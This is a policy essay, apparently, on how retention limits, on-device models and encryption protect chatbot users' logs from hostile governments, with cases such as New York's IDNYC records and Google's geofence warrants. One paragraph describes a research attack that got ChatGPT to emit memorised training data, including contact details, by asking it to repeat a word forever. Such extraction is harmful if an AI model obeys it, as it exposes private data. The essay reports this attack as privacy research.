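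Anthropic went to court over the US government's decision to label it a security risk. MLex's *ACLU, others support Anthropic's US challenge to security risk label* (2026) quotes civil liberties groups that backed the company and complained of "enormous gaps" in American privacy law. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported in November 2026 that a federal court in California had found one such designation to be unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech, while an appeals court had upheld another.

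### Does the law fail when people need it most?

Pessimists argue that legal limits are strongest under governments with little wish to abuse chat logs and collapse under governments that want to. Germany in 1933 fits this view closely. These limits also do not delete the records, so a user who trusted them may have left a fuller log for a later, abusive government to read.

Optimists argue that legal limits can work against the many governments that are hostile but not all-powerful. Alabama's leaders controlled the state's courts and police and still failed to get the NAACP's membership list. American census law kept the FBI out of individual records for about two years, even though powerful officials wanted them. Most governments that turn against a minority also face elections, judges appointed before the change, and officials who don't want to break the law. Each warrant takes time and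 leaves a paper trail, so searching millions of people is harder than searching one.

Each side is right about some governments. Legal limits probably do much to restrain an overreaching police force, a vindictive prosecutor or a regional government with independent courts above it. They offer little protection against a national government that controls both the legislature and the courts, and even less to people in other countries. A rule against reverse searches seems especially worthwhile, because it would prevent the easiest kind of mass persecution as long as judges enforced it.

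Delaying government access is useful only if someone deletes the records in the meantime. The officials who defended the census records kept them, so the records still existed when Congress changed the law. Jackie O'Neil, a Harvard law student whom Pfefferkorn quotes, observed that police are "at the mercy of" technology companies unless a law forces those companies to keep or organise their data. As long as no such law exists, a provider can delete what a later government might demand.

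## How much do limits on retention protect?

A provider that deletes every message after a fixed time holds only the messages sent within that time. A government that seizes the logs gets only those messages, no matter how much it has changed the law.

### The arithmetic

If a user writes 10 messages a day for five years, the provider will hold 18,250 messages if it deletes nothing and 300 under a 30-day limit, about 98 per cent fewer. Once someone has used the service for longer than the retention period, the number stored is messages per day times days of retention.

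| Retention period | Messages exposed after five years | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 18,250 | None |
| 3 years | 10,950 | 40% |
| 18 months | About 5,480 | 70% |
| 90 days | 900 | 95% |
| 30 days | 300 | 98% |
| 3 days | 30 | 99.8% |

One message can be enough to convict, so making a log 98 per cent smaller doesn't make the user 98 per cent safer. Her risk depends on whether a dangerous message falls within the retention period. If a woman asks a dangerous question about once a year, at random times, there is roughly an 8 per cent chance that the last 30 days contain one. If she asks one about once a week, the chance is almost 99 per cent.

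Short retention therefore protects people most when they rarely mentioned their secret, such as an abortion or a brief interest in a party that the government later banned. It gives little protection to a man who mentions his boyfriend most evenings. It also does little to hide traits such as gender, which Zaman and Garimella's model could predict almost as well from a twentieth of someone's history as from all of it.

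Automatic deletion also helps people who expect persecution. In the United States, about ten weeks pass between a presidential election and the inauguration. A user who stopped using the chatbot on election night would have an empty log by mid-December without having to delete anything.

### When somebody stops the deletion

A preservation order or a new law can switch off the limit. From that day, the 300-message log grows by 10 messages a day. After a year it contains 3,950, and after almost five years it is as large as if the provider had never deleted anything. But it includes no messages sent more than 30 days before the order.

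The harm depends a good deal on whether users know about the order. They can stop confiding in the chatbot if it is public, but if it is secret they go on writing as though the provider were still deleting their messages. American courts often impose such secrecy. Signal (2021), the organisation that runs the encrypted messaging app, describes a search warrant in California that came with a gag order. A judge extended the gag order four times, and the court never acknowledged Signal's motion to lift part of it.

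Routine preservation demands are narrow and temporary. American investigators can renew a 90-day preservation request once. Under the EU's regulation on electronic evidence, a prosecutor can order preservation for 60 days, plus another 30, without a judge. An order that covers everybody, like the one OpenAI received in the New York Times case, is a larger danger. A patient government could obtain one a year before it planned to search the logs. Retention limits therefore protect better against a sudden coup than against a government that plans ahead.

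### New York's identity cards

New York City tried to write a deletion date into law in case a hostile government took power. In 2014 it created IDNYC, an identity card for any resident over 14, regardless of immigration status. Applicants had to prove their identity, and many used a foreign passport. The copy in the city's files suggested that the applicant was not an American citizen.

The first draft of the law banned the city from keeping copies. According to City Limits, a local news site, the police wanted the copies to investigate fraud, and supporters of the card needed the police to accept the card. Under the final law, the city kept copies for two years. The law also gave officials until 31 December 2016 to decide whether to destroy the whole collection, so that they could shred it before an anti-immigrant president took office. If they made no decision by then, they had to destroy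 it.

The civil liberties group NYCLU refused to support the programme because police and federal agencies could get the documents without showing probable cause. New Haven and San Francisco had run similar programmes for years without keeping any copies.

In November 2016 Donald Trump won the presidency after pledging to deport millions of people. Two Republican members of the state assembly, Ronald Castorina and Nicole Malliotakis, requested the records under New York's freedom of information law. On 5 December they sued to stop the city from destroying them, and a judge put the destruction on hold the same day, according to *In the matter of Ronald Castorina, Jr. and Nicole Malliotakis* (New York Supreme Court, Richmond County). Two days later, the official in charge of the programme found that the city no longer needed the records, but the judge's order prevented him from destroying them.

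At hearings in January, Castorina said he worried that terrorists could use the cards to open bank accounts. The head of a police union testified that the documents could help detectives trace a suspect through old addresses or relatives. But John Miller, the police department's deputy commissioner for intelligence, thought keeping the records was the greater security risk, since hackers could break into any network, including the city's.

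Judge Philip Minardo dismissed the case on 3 April 2017. He held that the two legislators had suffered no injury that entitled them to challenge the policy. He also held that the freedom of information law covers access to records an agency has but does not require the agency to keep them.

By then Trump had been president for ten weeks. Minardo had given the legislators until 17 April to appeal, but they asked for more time and filed a second lawsuit in Manhattan. In May, DNAinfo (2017) cited Jeffrey Alfano, a lawyer on their side, as saying that these steps forced the city to keep the records.

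In the second lawsuit, the legislators asked for the documents with the personal details blacked out. The judge refused in *Matter of Castorina v New York City Human Resources Admin* (Bannon, 2019). The city had scanned 886,491 documents, of which 42 per cent were machine-readable foreign passports. She accepted that revealing applicants' details could endanger them. Blacking out those details would have taken more than 66,000 hours and produced a stack of nearly blank paper about 700 feet tall.

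The city seems to have eventually destroyed the documents. Grench (2026), in *Mamdani Promised to Protect Immigrant Data. Will it Be Enough?*, describes Mayor Bill de Blasio's administration as having shredded them, but she gives no date and neither judge recorded one. Although the city won both cases, it missed its own deadline by at least four months, and the administration it had worried about was already in office during that time.

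The purge was easy to challenge because the city had set a single date for it. Opponents knew what the city would destroy and when, and they had almost a month after the election to go to court. If the city had kept no copies, as the first draft required, a judge would have had nothing to freeze. In December 2016 the city decided to stop copying new applicants' documents.

A city official testified at the hearings that the application itself and the photograph would remain after the purge. NYC HRA's *New York City Identity Card Program Quarterly Report* (2026) describes software that compares each new applicant's photo with a database of earlier applicants. The programme gave no applicant's information to law enforcement in the last quarter of 2025. But a government that seized the database would have photographs of a large part of the city's population, though not the passports that showed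 who was probably foreign.

Elizabeth Daniel Vasquez, an expert on data leakage, told Grench that the city should consider destroying other data too. She didn't know how an agency holding such data could resist a court order for it.

### What Signal could hand over

Signal's replies to subpoenas show how little investigators get from a provider that keeps almost no data. *Government Requests* lists eight sets of legal demands that Signal has published since 2016, seven from American authorities and one from Luxembourg.

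In the first case, a federal grand jury in Virginia wanted information about two phone numbers. One had no Signal account. For the other, the company behind the app supplied the time the user had opened the account and the date they last connected, according to The Intercept's *Subpoena to encrypted app provider highlights overbroad FBI requests for information* (2016). The Californian warrant of 2021 demanded a name, address, correspondence, contacts, groups and call records. Signal again supplied account creation and last connection dates.

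American prosecutors appear to have learned what to expect from Signal. Signal (2026) describes a subpoena for only those dates, covering 37 phone numbers. Seven of the numbers had no account, and Signal had nothing from the period in question for another 24, which left six. The news site anoni.net (2026) reports that a further subpoena in October 2026 named four numbers, one of which had an account.

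Signal's method is stronger than deletion because its servers never hold readable messages, so there would be none to preserve under a preservation order. A chatbot provider usually has to process the user's text to answer it. With retention rules alone, the closest it can come to Signal's protection is to discard the text as soon as it has replied, and a government that controlled the company could quickly reverse that policy.

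Even the two dates Signal keeps can be dangerous in some countries. Turkish courts convicted people largely for having used ByLock, and a government that treated Signal the same way would need little more than proof of an account. Signal messages also remain on users' phones, where police can read them if they can unlock the device.

### Copies that outlast the limit

A 30-day limit holds only if it covers every copy of a chat, and backups are the most common exception. Engineers usually can't remove one conversation from a stored system snapshot, so the conversation stays there until they discard the snapshot. If a provider deletes chats after 30 days but keeps its snapshots for another 180, someone who seizes both can read chats from the last 210 days. For the user in the example, that is 2,100 messages instead of 300.

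A provider can encrypt each day's chats with a separate key and destroy the key when the retention period ends. This makes every copy unreadable at once, including those in backups, unless a backup also contains the key.

Chats that safety software has flagged are a smaller but more dangerous collection. Suppose the software flags one message in a hundred and the provider keeps flagged messages for two years. The example user would then have about 73 flagged messages on file, compared with 300 messages in the ordinary log, but the flagged messages would go back 24 times as far. A persecutor would probably start with them because the software picked them for looking suspicious.

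If a chatbot has saved the fact that a user is gay in a memory or profile, deleting the chats in which he said so protects him very little. Companies have overlooked this kind of copy before, or chosen to keep it. In 2023 Amazon agreed to pay $25 million to settle a US government complaint about its voice assistant, Alexa. The government alleged that Amazon had kept children's voice recordings indefinitely, and had sometimes kept the written transcripts after parents asked it to delete the recordings.

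Advertising may create more derived data. In February 2026 OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT with some American users. *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* reports that the system can use past chats and stored memories to choose advertisements for users who have memory turned on. If OpenAI records which topics it matches to a user, that record also needs a deletion date.

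Contractors and litigants keep copies of chats on their own computers, where the provider's software can't delete them. A contract can require a contractor to erase its copy, and courts often order litigants to destroy theirs when a case ends, but a case can last for years. Christakis found that providers disclose too little about the vendors they share chats with for users to judge who might read their conversations. He wants providers to state which vendors receive readable text and which receive only edited or derived data.

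### Removing a person from a trained model

A language model doesn't store its training data as files, but it can memorise passages. In 2023 researchers led by Milad Nasr asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever. It eventually began producing text from its training data instead, including some people's contact details. The researchers recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages for about $200. Models memorise a passage more readily if it appears many times in the training data, so a remark made once in a chat is at much less risk than a phone number on a hundred web pages.

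The only sure way to remove a person's data from a model is to retrain it without that data, which is far too expensive to do for every request. In 2021 a team led by Lucas Bourtoule proposed a cheaper way to retrain. The developer divides the training data into parts, trains a separate model on each and combines their answers. When somebody asks for deletion, the developer retrains only the model trained on that person's data. This is hard to apply to chatbots, because much of a large language model's ability comes from training on all the data together.

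Other methods adjust the finished model so that it stops producing the unwanted information. It is hard to tell whether they remove the information or only hide it. In 2024, Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues tested several such methods designed to keep the model useful for everything else. The treated models retained, on average, 21 per cent of what they were supposed to have forgotten. When the researchers compressed the models by storing their numbers less precisely, a routine way to make them cheaper to run, the figure rose to 83 per cent, which showed that most of the information had been hidden rather than removed.

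A provider can also filter what the model tells users, but that leaves the model unchanged, and a government that seized it could remove the filter. Keeping chats out of training is much more reliable than trying to remove them from the model afterwards.

Regulators have sometimes gone further and ordered a company to delete a whole model. Everalbum, an American photo-storage company, promised to erase users' pictures when they closed their accounts, but kept the pictures indefinitely. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, made it delete the pictures and the facial recognition models it had built from users' photos. In 2024 European data protection authorities said they could order a developer to erase a model it had trained unlawfully. A regulator seems very unlikely to order the deletion of a chatbot with a billion users over a few people's chats.

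### Laws that require deletion and laws that forbid it

The best-known legal limit on retention is the storage limitation rule in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which prohibits keeping personal data longer than necessary. The rule sets no fixed period, so each company chooses its own and must be able to justify it. A provider can argue that its users want an unlimited chat history.

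The rule also lets a company keep data indefinitely once it no longer identifies anyone. That works for a table of ages and postcodes, but it works badly for chats because they often identify people even without an account name.

The GDPR also gives people a right to erasure, which they can use when a company no longer needs their data, when they withdraw the consent the company relied on, or when the company has used the data unlawfully. The company normally has a month to respond. But the right does not apply where EU or national law requires the company to keep the data, or where the company needs the data for a legal claim. A parliament can therefore suspend the right for chat logs by passing a law that requires providers to store them.

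Retention limits can be slow to enforce. In 2019 Berlin's data protection authority fined Deutsche Wohnen, a large landlord, €14.5 million for keeping tenants' old financial and personal records in an archive that could not delete them. The company challenged the fine, and the dispute was still in the courts four years later.

Other laws set a minimum retention period. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically, and the companies that build or use such systems must keep those logs for at least six months. High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring, policing and asylum decisions. These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in late 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them by up to 16 months.

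The AI Act's logging requirements pose only a limited threat to ordinary chatbot users. General conversation isn't a high-risk use, the required logs cover how the system operated and not necessarily everything people typed, and the minimum retention period doesn't apply where data protection law requires otherwise. A job applicant interviewed by an AI system has more reason to worry, since the logs might include their answers.

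Some countries have broader requirements. China's Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to keep network logs for at least six months, and India requires companies to keep their computer system logs for 180 days. These are mainly technical records, but Russia requires telecoms and messaging companies to store the content of messages for up to six months. If a government applied a six-month minimum to the text of chats, the example user would have about 1,800 messages on file, six times as many as under a 30-day limit.

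The EU once required phone and internet companies to store records of everyone's communications, though not the content, for between six months and two years. The Court of Justice of the European Union struck down that law in 2014 because it interfered too much with privacy. In later rulings, the Court has allowed governments to order general storage for a limited time when they face a serious threat to national security. This exception is sensible for a government acting in good faith, but a persecuting government would invoke it too.

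### What a retention rule needs

Deletion has to be automatic. New York's law got this right by requiring the records to be deleted even if officials did nothing, but it scheduled the purge for a single date instead of spreading it over the previous two years. If software deletes some records every day, opponents have no single event to block, and a judge who halts the process can save only the records that remain.

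The rule also has to cover data derived from chats, such as memories and profiles. Otherwise, a company could comply with a 30-day limit by summarising every chat on day 29 and deleting the original on day 30. A memory or profile should expire no later than the chats it came from, unless the user asks to keep it, so the provider has to record which chats contributed to each one.

Some exceptions to retention limits are reasonable, since providers have safety reasons for keeping certain chats longer and courts need evidence. Each exception should have its own time limit and apply only to particular accounts or conversations. A law could forbid preservation orders that cover all users, much as some courts have forbidden reverse searches. Providers could also publish how many chats they hold under each exception, so that outsiders would notice a large increase.

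Someone outside the company has to check that it deletes chats on schedule. Christakis recommends a mode for people with especially sensitive needs, with no training on their chats and strict, verifiable retention limits. An auditor could verify those limits by typing distinctive phrases into test accounts, waiting for the retention period to end, and then searching the provider's live systems, backups and contractors' copies for the phrases. Signal's published replies to grand jury subpoenas provide a rougher check, because a company that lied about what it held would risk prosecution.

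An audit can find a forgotten copy, but not one that the company has hidden. Everalbum's users could not see that their pictures were still on its servers. Legal protection for employees who report hidden copies would help, because employees are often the only people who know where the copies are.

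## How much does running the model on the user's own device protect?

If the model runs on the user's own phone or computer, the provider doesn't have to receive the chat. If it doesn't, it has no copy to delete on schedule or preserve under a court order, but the user has to use a weaker model and look after the log themselves.

### What stays and what leaves

To run a model locally, a user downloads its weights (the billions of numbers that determine its answers) and a program that uses them. The program computes the answers on the device, which requires no internet connection. Free programs such as Ollama and LM Studio run *open-weight models*, whose weights anyone can download. Some phones come with a small model built in.

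In practice, a device with a local model may still send out a good deal.

| What leaves the device | Who receives it | What a government could demand |
|---|---|---|
| Requests to download the model and its updates | The publisher or app store | An account or IP address, the dates and the model's name |
| Web searches | The search company | The search terms and whatever identifies the user |
| Crash reports | The app's developer | Technical data, sometimes with fragments of a chat |
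| Requests that the local model can't handle | The provider of a larger model | The text, as with any other chat log |
| Backups | The backup service | The whole history, if the service can read it |

A user who disconnects the computer after the download avoids everything except the first row. Most people will want web searches, though, and many will want a stronger model for hard questions.

In *Intelligence per Watt* (2025), Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues simulated a system that answered requests with small models on an Apple computer where it could and sent the rest to a large hosted model. Even with perfect sorting, 19.3 per cent of requests went to the hosted model. At that rate, someone who writes 10 messages a day would send the hosted model about 3,500 in five years. Mixed systems need retention limits too, because a provider that deleted nothing would by then hold more than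 ten times as many of that person's messages as an entirely hosted service with a 30-day limit.

Such a system also decides which requests to send off the device by how difficult they are, regardless of how much they could endanger the user. It is more likely to send a question about asylum law than a request for a recipe, and it may have to include earlier messages to give the larger model enough context.

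### Google's location history

The closest precedent is Google's Location History, which recorded where a user's phone had been and stored the record on Google's servers. Resch reports in *Beyond Geofence Warrants* that about 592 million accounts had it turned on in October 2018, and that it logged a position every two minutes on average. Google had to search all of those accounts for each geofence warrant, and at their peak these warrants made up over a quarter of the warrants it received in the United States.

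Police sent geofence warrants to other companies, including Apple and Uber, but only Google is publicly known to have provided data. Daring Fireball's *Google to Change How It Handles Location History Data* (2023) explains that Apple had never collected locations in a form that anyone could search in bulk.

In a brief to the Supreme Court, Google (2026) said it had objected to more than 3,000 of these warrants since 2022, and that police never replied in over 2,500 of those cases. One warrant covered 489 acres of Albuquerque and would have exposed more than 3,000 users, including over a thousand people attending funeral services at the Islamic Center of New Mexico. The main suspect was not among them, because he had never turned on Location History.

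On 12 December 2023 Google announced that it would keep the history on users' phones instead. *Updates to Location History and new controls coming soon to Maps* presented the change as a way to give people more control and didn't mention warrants. Google also cut the default retention period for new users from 18 months to three.

By July 2025 Google had deleted its old Location History records or moved them to users' phones, and it could no longer use Location History to answer geofence warrants. The government told the Supreme Court that the one exception was any data Google had kept for warrants and preservation requests that arrived before the move.

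The change took about nineteen months. At that pace, a company that began a similar change on the night of an American presidential election would still be working on it more than a year after the inauguration. Users also lost the ability to see their history on the web (9to5Google, 2024), and Google warned that people who missed the deadline to update their settings might lose some or all of that history.

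### What investigators used instead

Police already had another way to find out whose phones had been near a place, the *tower dump*, in which a phone company identifies every phone that connected to a particular mast during a set period. Resch describes a New Jersey robbery case in which investigators obtained data on about 10,477 phone users. The state did not dispute that all but three of them had nothing to do with the crime.

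There are also "area searches", which use phone companies' signal-timing data. NACDL, an association of American criminal defence lawyers, notes that these searches cover phones nobody was using at the time, whose owners never opted in to anything.

Federal agencies can avoid warrants by buying location data that phone apps pass to advertisers. Customs and Border Protection did so from 2018 to 2023. In 2025 ICE signed a contract that included Webloc, a product that lets agents draw a boundary on a map and see which phones were inside it.

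Courts have begun to restrict some of these substitutes. After the Supreme Court's Chatrie ruling on location data, a federal judge in Mississippi held in August 2026 that no tower dump warrant can be constitutional, according to Arnold & Porter's *Signal Lost* (2026). That decision doesn't bind other courts, and FindLaw says the dispute could reach the Supreme Court. When the government buys data, it doesn't request a warrant, so a judge has no opportunity to refuse one.

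Google's change thus removed the most precise source but did not end the practice. Moving chats to users' devices might work better, because masts and apps can still locate a phone, whereas no phone company has a record of what someone asked a model on their own laptop. The nearest substitute for a chat log is a search history, which Zaman and Garimella found about as revealing for many traits. Running the model locally therefore does little to protect someone who asks it about abortion pills and then looks up the same thing on Google.

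Moving chat onto users' devices would also be harder for an AI company. Location History was an optional feature whose data any phone could store, but chat is these companies' main product, and few people own a device that can run the best models.

### How good local models are

Memory is the main constraint. The weights take up roughly

*gigabytes of memory = billions of weights × bits per weight ÷ 8*

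Developers often publish models with 16 bits per weight, and users can compress the weights to 4 bits each with some loss of accuracy. A model with 27 billion weights then needs about 14 gigabytes of memory instead of 54, plus some room for the conversation, so it fits on a good gaming graphics card. A model with 700 billion weights would need 350 gigabytes even after compression, far more than almost any home computer has.

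Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that models running on a single top gaming graphics card, costing under $2,500, matched the best hosted models of 6 to 12 months earlier. Its data ended in August 2025. If the gap has stayed the same, models on such a card now roughly match the best hosted models from between December 2025 and June 2026. Epoch AI cautions that the real gap may be longer, because developers more often tune small models for particular tests.

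Evidence from this year is limited. Neoteric (2026), an unsigned blog, reports that a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 77.2 per cent on a standard coding test, against 87.6 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7, a leading hosted model. Both models came out in April.

Epoch AI has newer figures for open-weight models of any size. The best of them trailed the best closed models by four months on average in early 2026, according to *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported wider gaps for some skills, at about seven months for visual reasoning in September and six to seven months for cyber skills in October. These figures understate the gap for models run on a user's own device, because the largest open-weight models usually run in data centres, where somebody else could log the chats.

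Saad-Falcon and colleagues tested local models on about a million questions. The best local model of 2023 answered 23.2 per cent of them successfully, and the best of 2025 answered 71.3 per cent. On ordinary chat, the best local model succeeded about 89 per cent of the time. A chat answer counted as successful if another AI judged it at least as good as the answer from a much larger open-weight model, which was not the best model available.

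That local model, GPT-OSS-120B, ran on an Apple computer with 128 gigabytes of memory. On an iPhone 16 Pro, which has 8 gigabytes, a much smaller model got 38 per cent right and took 37 seconds per question. The smaller model took under four seconds on the computer. Phones are improving, but most people in the world have one much cheaper than an iPhone 16 Pro.

Local models are far worse as agents. On a test of assistant tasks that require tools, the best local model Saad-Falcon and colleagues ran on the Apple computer completed 14 per cent. It completed only 16 per cent on a server with eight data-centre chips, so better home hardware wouldn't have helped much.

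Many of the questions that could endanger someone later are ordinary chat, such as how to tell a parent about a boyfriend or what happens when a visa expires. A good home computer can already run a model that can answer many of these. People who want an agent to manage their email will probably keep using a hosted model, which will have access to whatever is in the inbox.

### When police take the device

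Murtuza (2026), in *Forensic Implications of Localized AI*, installed three popular programs for running local models on Windows and Linux computers, then looked for traces as a police examiner would. The computers held users' prompts in plain text, as well as logs of which models they had used. Murtuza assumed the disk was unencrypted. Modern phones normally encrypt their storage, so police need the passcode or a way around it.

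Authorities often have a way to get into a person's device. British law allows courts to jail people who refuse to hand over a password. American police generally need a warrant to search a phone, but border officers search tens of thousands of travellers' devices a year without one. In Belarus, officers have opened apps on detainees' phones.

Local storage can even increase the danger to someone the police already suspect. If the program never deletes anything, their laptop will hold years of chats, while a hosted service with a 30-day limit would have only the last month's. Programs for local models should therefore delete old chats by default, as hosted services should.

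Deletion works better when nobody else has a copy. If Kiryl, the Belarusian who photographed military vehicles, had only talked to a model running on his phone, deleting the chat would probably have protected him, as long as no backup existed and the phone had really erased it.

### Backups and forced updates

A backup can return the logs to a central store without the user noticing. Many people back up their whole phone or home folder to a cloud service, and the backup may include the chats that a local model's program saves. If the service has the encryption key, a government can demand the contents just as it would from a chatbot provider. Google encrypts backups of the new location history so that it can't read them. To get the same protection, a local chat program would need to encrypt its backups this way or leave its files out of them.

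A government could also order a company to change the software on the device. In 2016 an American court ordered Apple to write a version of its operating system that would let the FBI guess the passcode of a dead gunman's iPhone. Apple refused, and the FBI withdrew the case after someone else unlocked the phone, so no higher court ruled on whether such an order was lawful.

In 2017, the Chinese authorities told residents of Ürümqi, the capital of Xinjiang, to install an app called Jingwang. Security researchers found that it compared the files on a phone with a list of banned files and reported any matches. Police checked people's phones in the street to see whether they had it. An app like this could also search AI chats stored on the phone for forbidden phrases.

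Hardware costs also limit who benefits. Migrants and poor people have as much reason as anyone to fear a future government, but most of them can't afford a $2,500 graphics card. As long as few people use local models, having one may also attract suspicion, as having ByLock did in Türkiye. A model that came with every cheap phone would protect more people, and having it would reveal nothing about them.

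### What it costs to search millions of devices

When chat logs are stored centrally, a government can search everyone's at once. In its 2018 ruling on phone location records, the Supreme Court observed that police could obtain them "at practically no expense". In the earlier example, reading 100 million people's chat logs would cost between $5.4 million and $540 million once the government had them.

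Suppose instead that the logs are on 100 million separate devices, and that an officer needs two hours to find, seize and copy each one. That comes to 200 million hours, or a year of full-time work for 100,000 officers, slightly more than the Stasi's entire full-time staff. A determined state could do it, but it would have to take those officers off other work before knowing which devices held anything of interest.

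People would also notice if the police took their phones, and they could tell a lawyer or a friend. After the first raids, others could delete their chats or leave the country. Users get no such warning when a government copies a provider's database. Spyware can read a phone without the owner's knowledge, but governments usually have to choose its targets one by one, and each attack risks exposing the security flaw it depends on.

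On-device processing does little to protect a well-known dissident, whose phone the police would seize anyway. It does much more to protect the millions of people no official has thought of yet, because a company that never received their prompts can't give a government a list of everyone who typed a certain one.

A compulsory software update is the main threat to this protection, since it could search every device with little more effort than searching a database. But the update would have to be installed on millions of phones, where security researchers could analyze it, as they did with Jingwang.

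## How much does encryption protect when the model has to read the text?

People who want a better model than their own computer can run have to send their text to a provider. Providers encrypt the text on its way to them and on their disks. But they hold the keys, so they can read it, and a court can make them hand it over.

### Who holds the keys

Encryption turns text into ciphertext, which is unreadable without the right key. Encryption *in transit* stops the internet company, or someone on the same café Wi-Fi, from reading a message on its way from the user's device to the provider's server, but the server decrypts it on arrival. Encryption *at rest* protects files on a disk, so someone who steals the disk can't read them. But the provider's software decrypts those files whenever a user opens an old chat, and the provider can use the same process to decrypt them for the police.

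With *end-to-end encryption*, only the communicating parties hold the keys, so the company carrying a message can't read it. This suits a messenger such as Signal, which only has to deliver the message. With a chatbot, the company's own computer is the other party. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* explains that complete end-to-end encryption "is not an option" because a large model needs the plain text to work out an answer.

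Engineers can try to compute on the text without decrypting it, encrypt only the saved history, or seal the server so that its owner can't look inside.

### Computing on encrypted text

*Fully homomorphic encryption* lets a server do arithmetic on encrypted numbers. The user's device would encrypt the prompt, the provider would run the model on the ciphertext, and only the device could decrypt the answer. A warrant served on the provider or a seizure of its servers would produce nothing readable.

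Running a chatbot on encrypted text is still far too slow. In 2024 researchers led by Jungho Moon ran BERT-base, a language model from 2018, on an encrypted text of 128 tokens. This took about ten minutes on a data-centre graphics processor, compared with a fraction of a second without encryption. BERT-base has about 110 million weights and can't hold a conversation. A chatbot has to run once for every token it writes, so even at BERT-base's speed a 300-token answer would take about two days, and modern chatbots are hundreds or thousands of times larger. Researchers keep making the method faster, but no large provider appears to run a chatbot this way.

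### Encrypting only the history

A provider can read each message while answering it, then save the conversation encrypted with a key that only the user's devices hold. Proton, a Swiss company, does this for its chatbot Lumo. *Signal creator Moxie Marlinspike wants to do for AI what he did* lists Lumo among the chatbots with end-to-end encryption, but Proton says its servers decrypt each prompt to answer it.

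This protects old messages about as well as immediate deletion would, while letting the user keep them. In the earlier example, a government that seized the provider could not read the user's 18,250 stored messages from five years, but it could read whatever she sent from then on. That may include old messages, because a device usually resends the earlier part of a conversation when its owner continues it.

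A user who loses the key loses the history. Police who unlock the user's phone can read everything the user can.

### How a sealed server works

The most ambitious approach uses a *trusted execution environment*, a sealed part of a processor meant to keep data unreadable even to the machine's operator. The processor encrypts the memory this part uses and blocks other software and administrators from reading it.

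Sealing alone isn't enough, because the operator could put a program inside that copies every chat. The user's device therefore has to find out which program is running before it sends anything. Engineers call this check *remote attestation*. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), which the company last updated in October 2026, describes it in detail. Simplified, it works like this:

1. Meta computes a digital fingerprint of each program it plans to run and enters it in a log kept by another company, Cloudflare.
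2. When the server starts, a security processor inside its AMD chip takes its own fingerprint of the software as it loads.
3. The user's phone connects and sends a random number.
4. The server creates a new pair of keys, one public and one private. The security processor signs a report that ties together the software's fingerprint, the public key and the phone's random number.
5. The phone checks that the signature comes from a genuine AMD chip, that the random number is the one it sent, and that the fingerprints are in Cloudflare's log and Meta has not withdrawn them. If any check fails, it sends nothing.
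6. The phone encrypts the message so that only that server can open it.

The random number stops an attacker from replaying an old report, and the public key in the report stops the attacker from passing off one machine's genuine report as another's. But the check only shows which program is running. Somebody outside the company still has to examine that program to establish whether it is safe.

Meta concedes that this technology "requires different security guarantees" from end-to-end encryption. Signal's secrecy depends on mathematics and the two phones, while a sealed server's secrecy also depends on the chip's design, the maker's signing keys and the physical safety of the machine. *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs* (Portnoy and Klosowski, 2026), written for EFF, argues that sealed hardware has not resolved the conflict between AI features and secure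 messaging.

### Apple, Meta and Confer

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for AI requests that its phones and computers can't handle alone. At first, it ran only on Apple's own chips. In June 2026, Apple rebuilt its assistant Siri around a custom version of Google's Gemini running on Nvidia processors, according to *Apple rebuilds Siri on Google AI and Nvidia chips at WWDC* (Stan, 2026). Some requests now go to sealed machines in Google's data centres.

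Meta launched Incognito Chat for WhatsApp and its Meta AI app on 13 May 2026. Will Cathcart, the head of WhatsApp, compared it to running "a giant phone for AI and we don't have the passcode", according to *WhatsApp Adds Meta AI Chats That Are Built to Be Fully Private*. *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* calls it the first mass-market case of confidentiality enforced by design rather than promised. Apple already had sealed servers two years earlier, but used them for features built into its devices, not for a chatbot that people confide in.

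The smaller service is Confer, a chatbot from Signal founder Moxie Marlinspike. It also uses a sealed server. The user's device creates and stores the key that encrypts the conversations, according to Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Signal’s founder is building a private chatbot*.

| | Apple's Private Cloud Compute | Meta's Incognito Chat | Confer |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company stores after answering | Nothing from the request | Nothing from the chat, which also disappears from the app by default | Nothing it can read without the key on the user's device |
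| What the sealed server logs | Measurements and records of a type that Apple defined and audited in advance | Approved log lines and numerical counters | Whatever its published software records |
| Who can check the software | Anyone, since Apple publishes every production version | Researchers whom Meta considers eligible | Anyone with the skill to reproduce the published software |

Apple's servers choose new random disk keys at each restart and never save the old ones, so anything a program wrote to disk by mistake becomes unreadable. Meta's servers have no database, and the phone sends the conversation so far with every new message. Cathcart says WhatsApp may later let users keep some of these chats, which would require storage that doesn't exist today.

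An honest company is most likely to leak chats by accident through its logs, for instance when an engineer records thousands of requests while fixing a fault. Apple removed the general logging tools and remote logins that engineers normally use. Meta's servers can export any log while starting up, before they have the key to read a message. After that, they can export only log lines on an approved list, which is part of the software that the phone checks.

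Outsiders can examine Apple's system more thoroughly than Meta's. Meta keeps its models and their standing instructions private, although it logs their fingerprints. It also notes that Cloudflare's log lacks the mathematical structure that would let outsiders detect a changed entry, so they have to trust Cloudflare not to change any. Meta's users can export a report of what their phone sent and which servers handled it. This may help a researcher but will mean little to most people.

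Professional auditors have checked parts of both systems. NCC Group (2025), a British security firm that Meta hired in January 2025, assessed WhatsApp's message-summary feature. Incognito Chat launched on the same foundations more than a year later. Apple's *Management’s Report of Its Assertions on the Effectiveness of Its Controls* (2026) says that Ernst & Young examined how Apple brings servers into its system, covering the year to April 2026. That period ended before Apple announced the move to Google's data centres. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says that the machines there would get full protections only gradually during the summer, so people who used the preview had less protection than the full design provides.

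Some text leaves Meta's sealed servers by design. When the model starts a web search, it sends a query in plain text to Meta's ordinary systems, which pass it to a search company. The model can send up to five queries per prompt, each up to 100 characters long, which is enough for the name of a small town and the words "abortion clinic". Meta doesn't attach the user's identity to the query, but somebody worried about a future government should probably still turn searching off before asking anything sensitive.

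### Hiding who is asking

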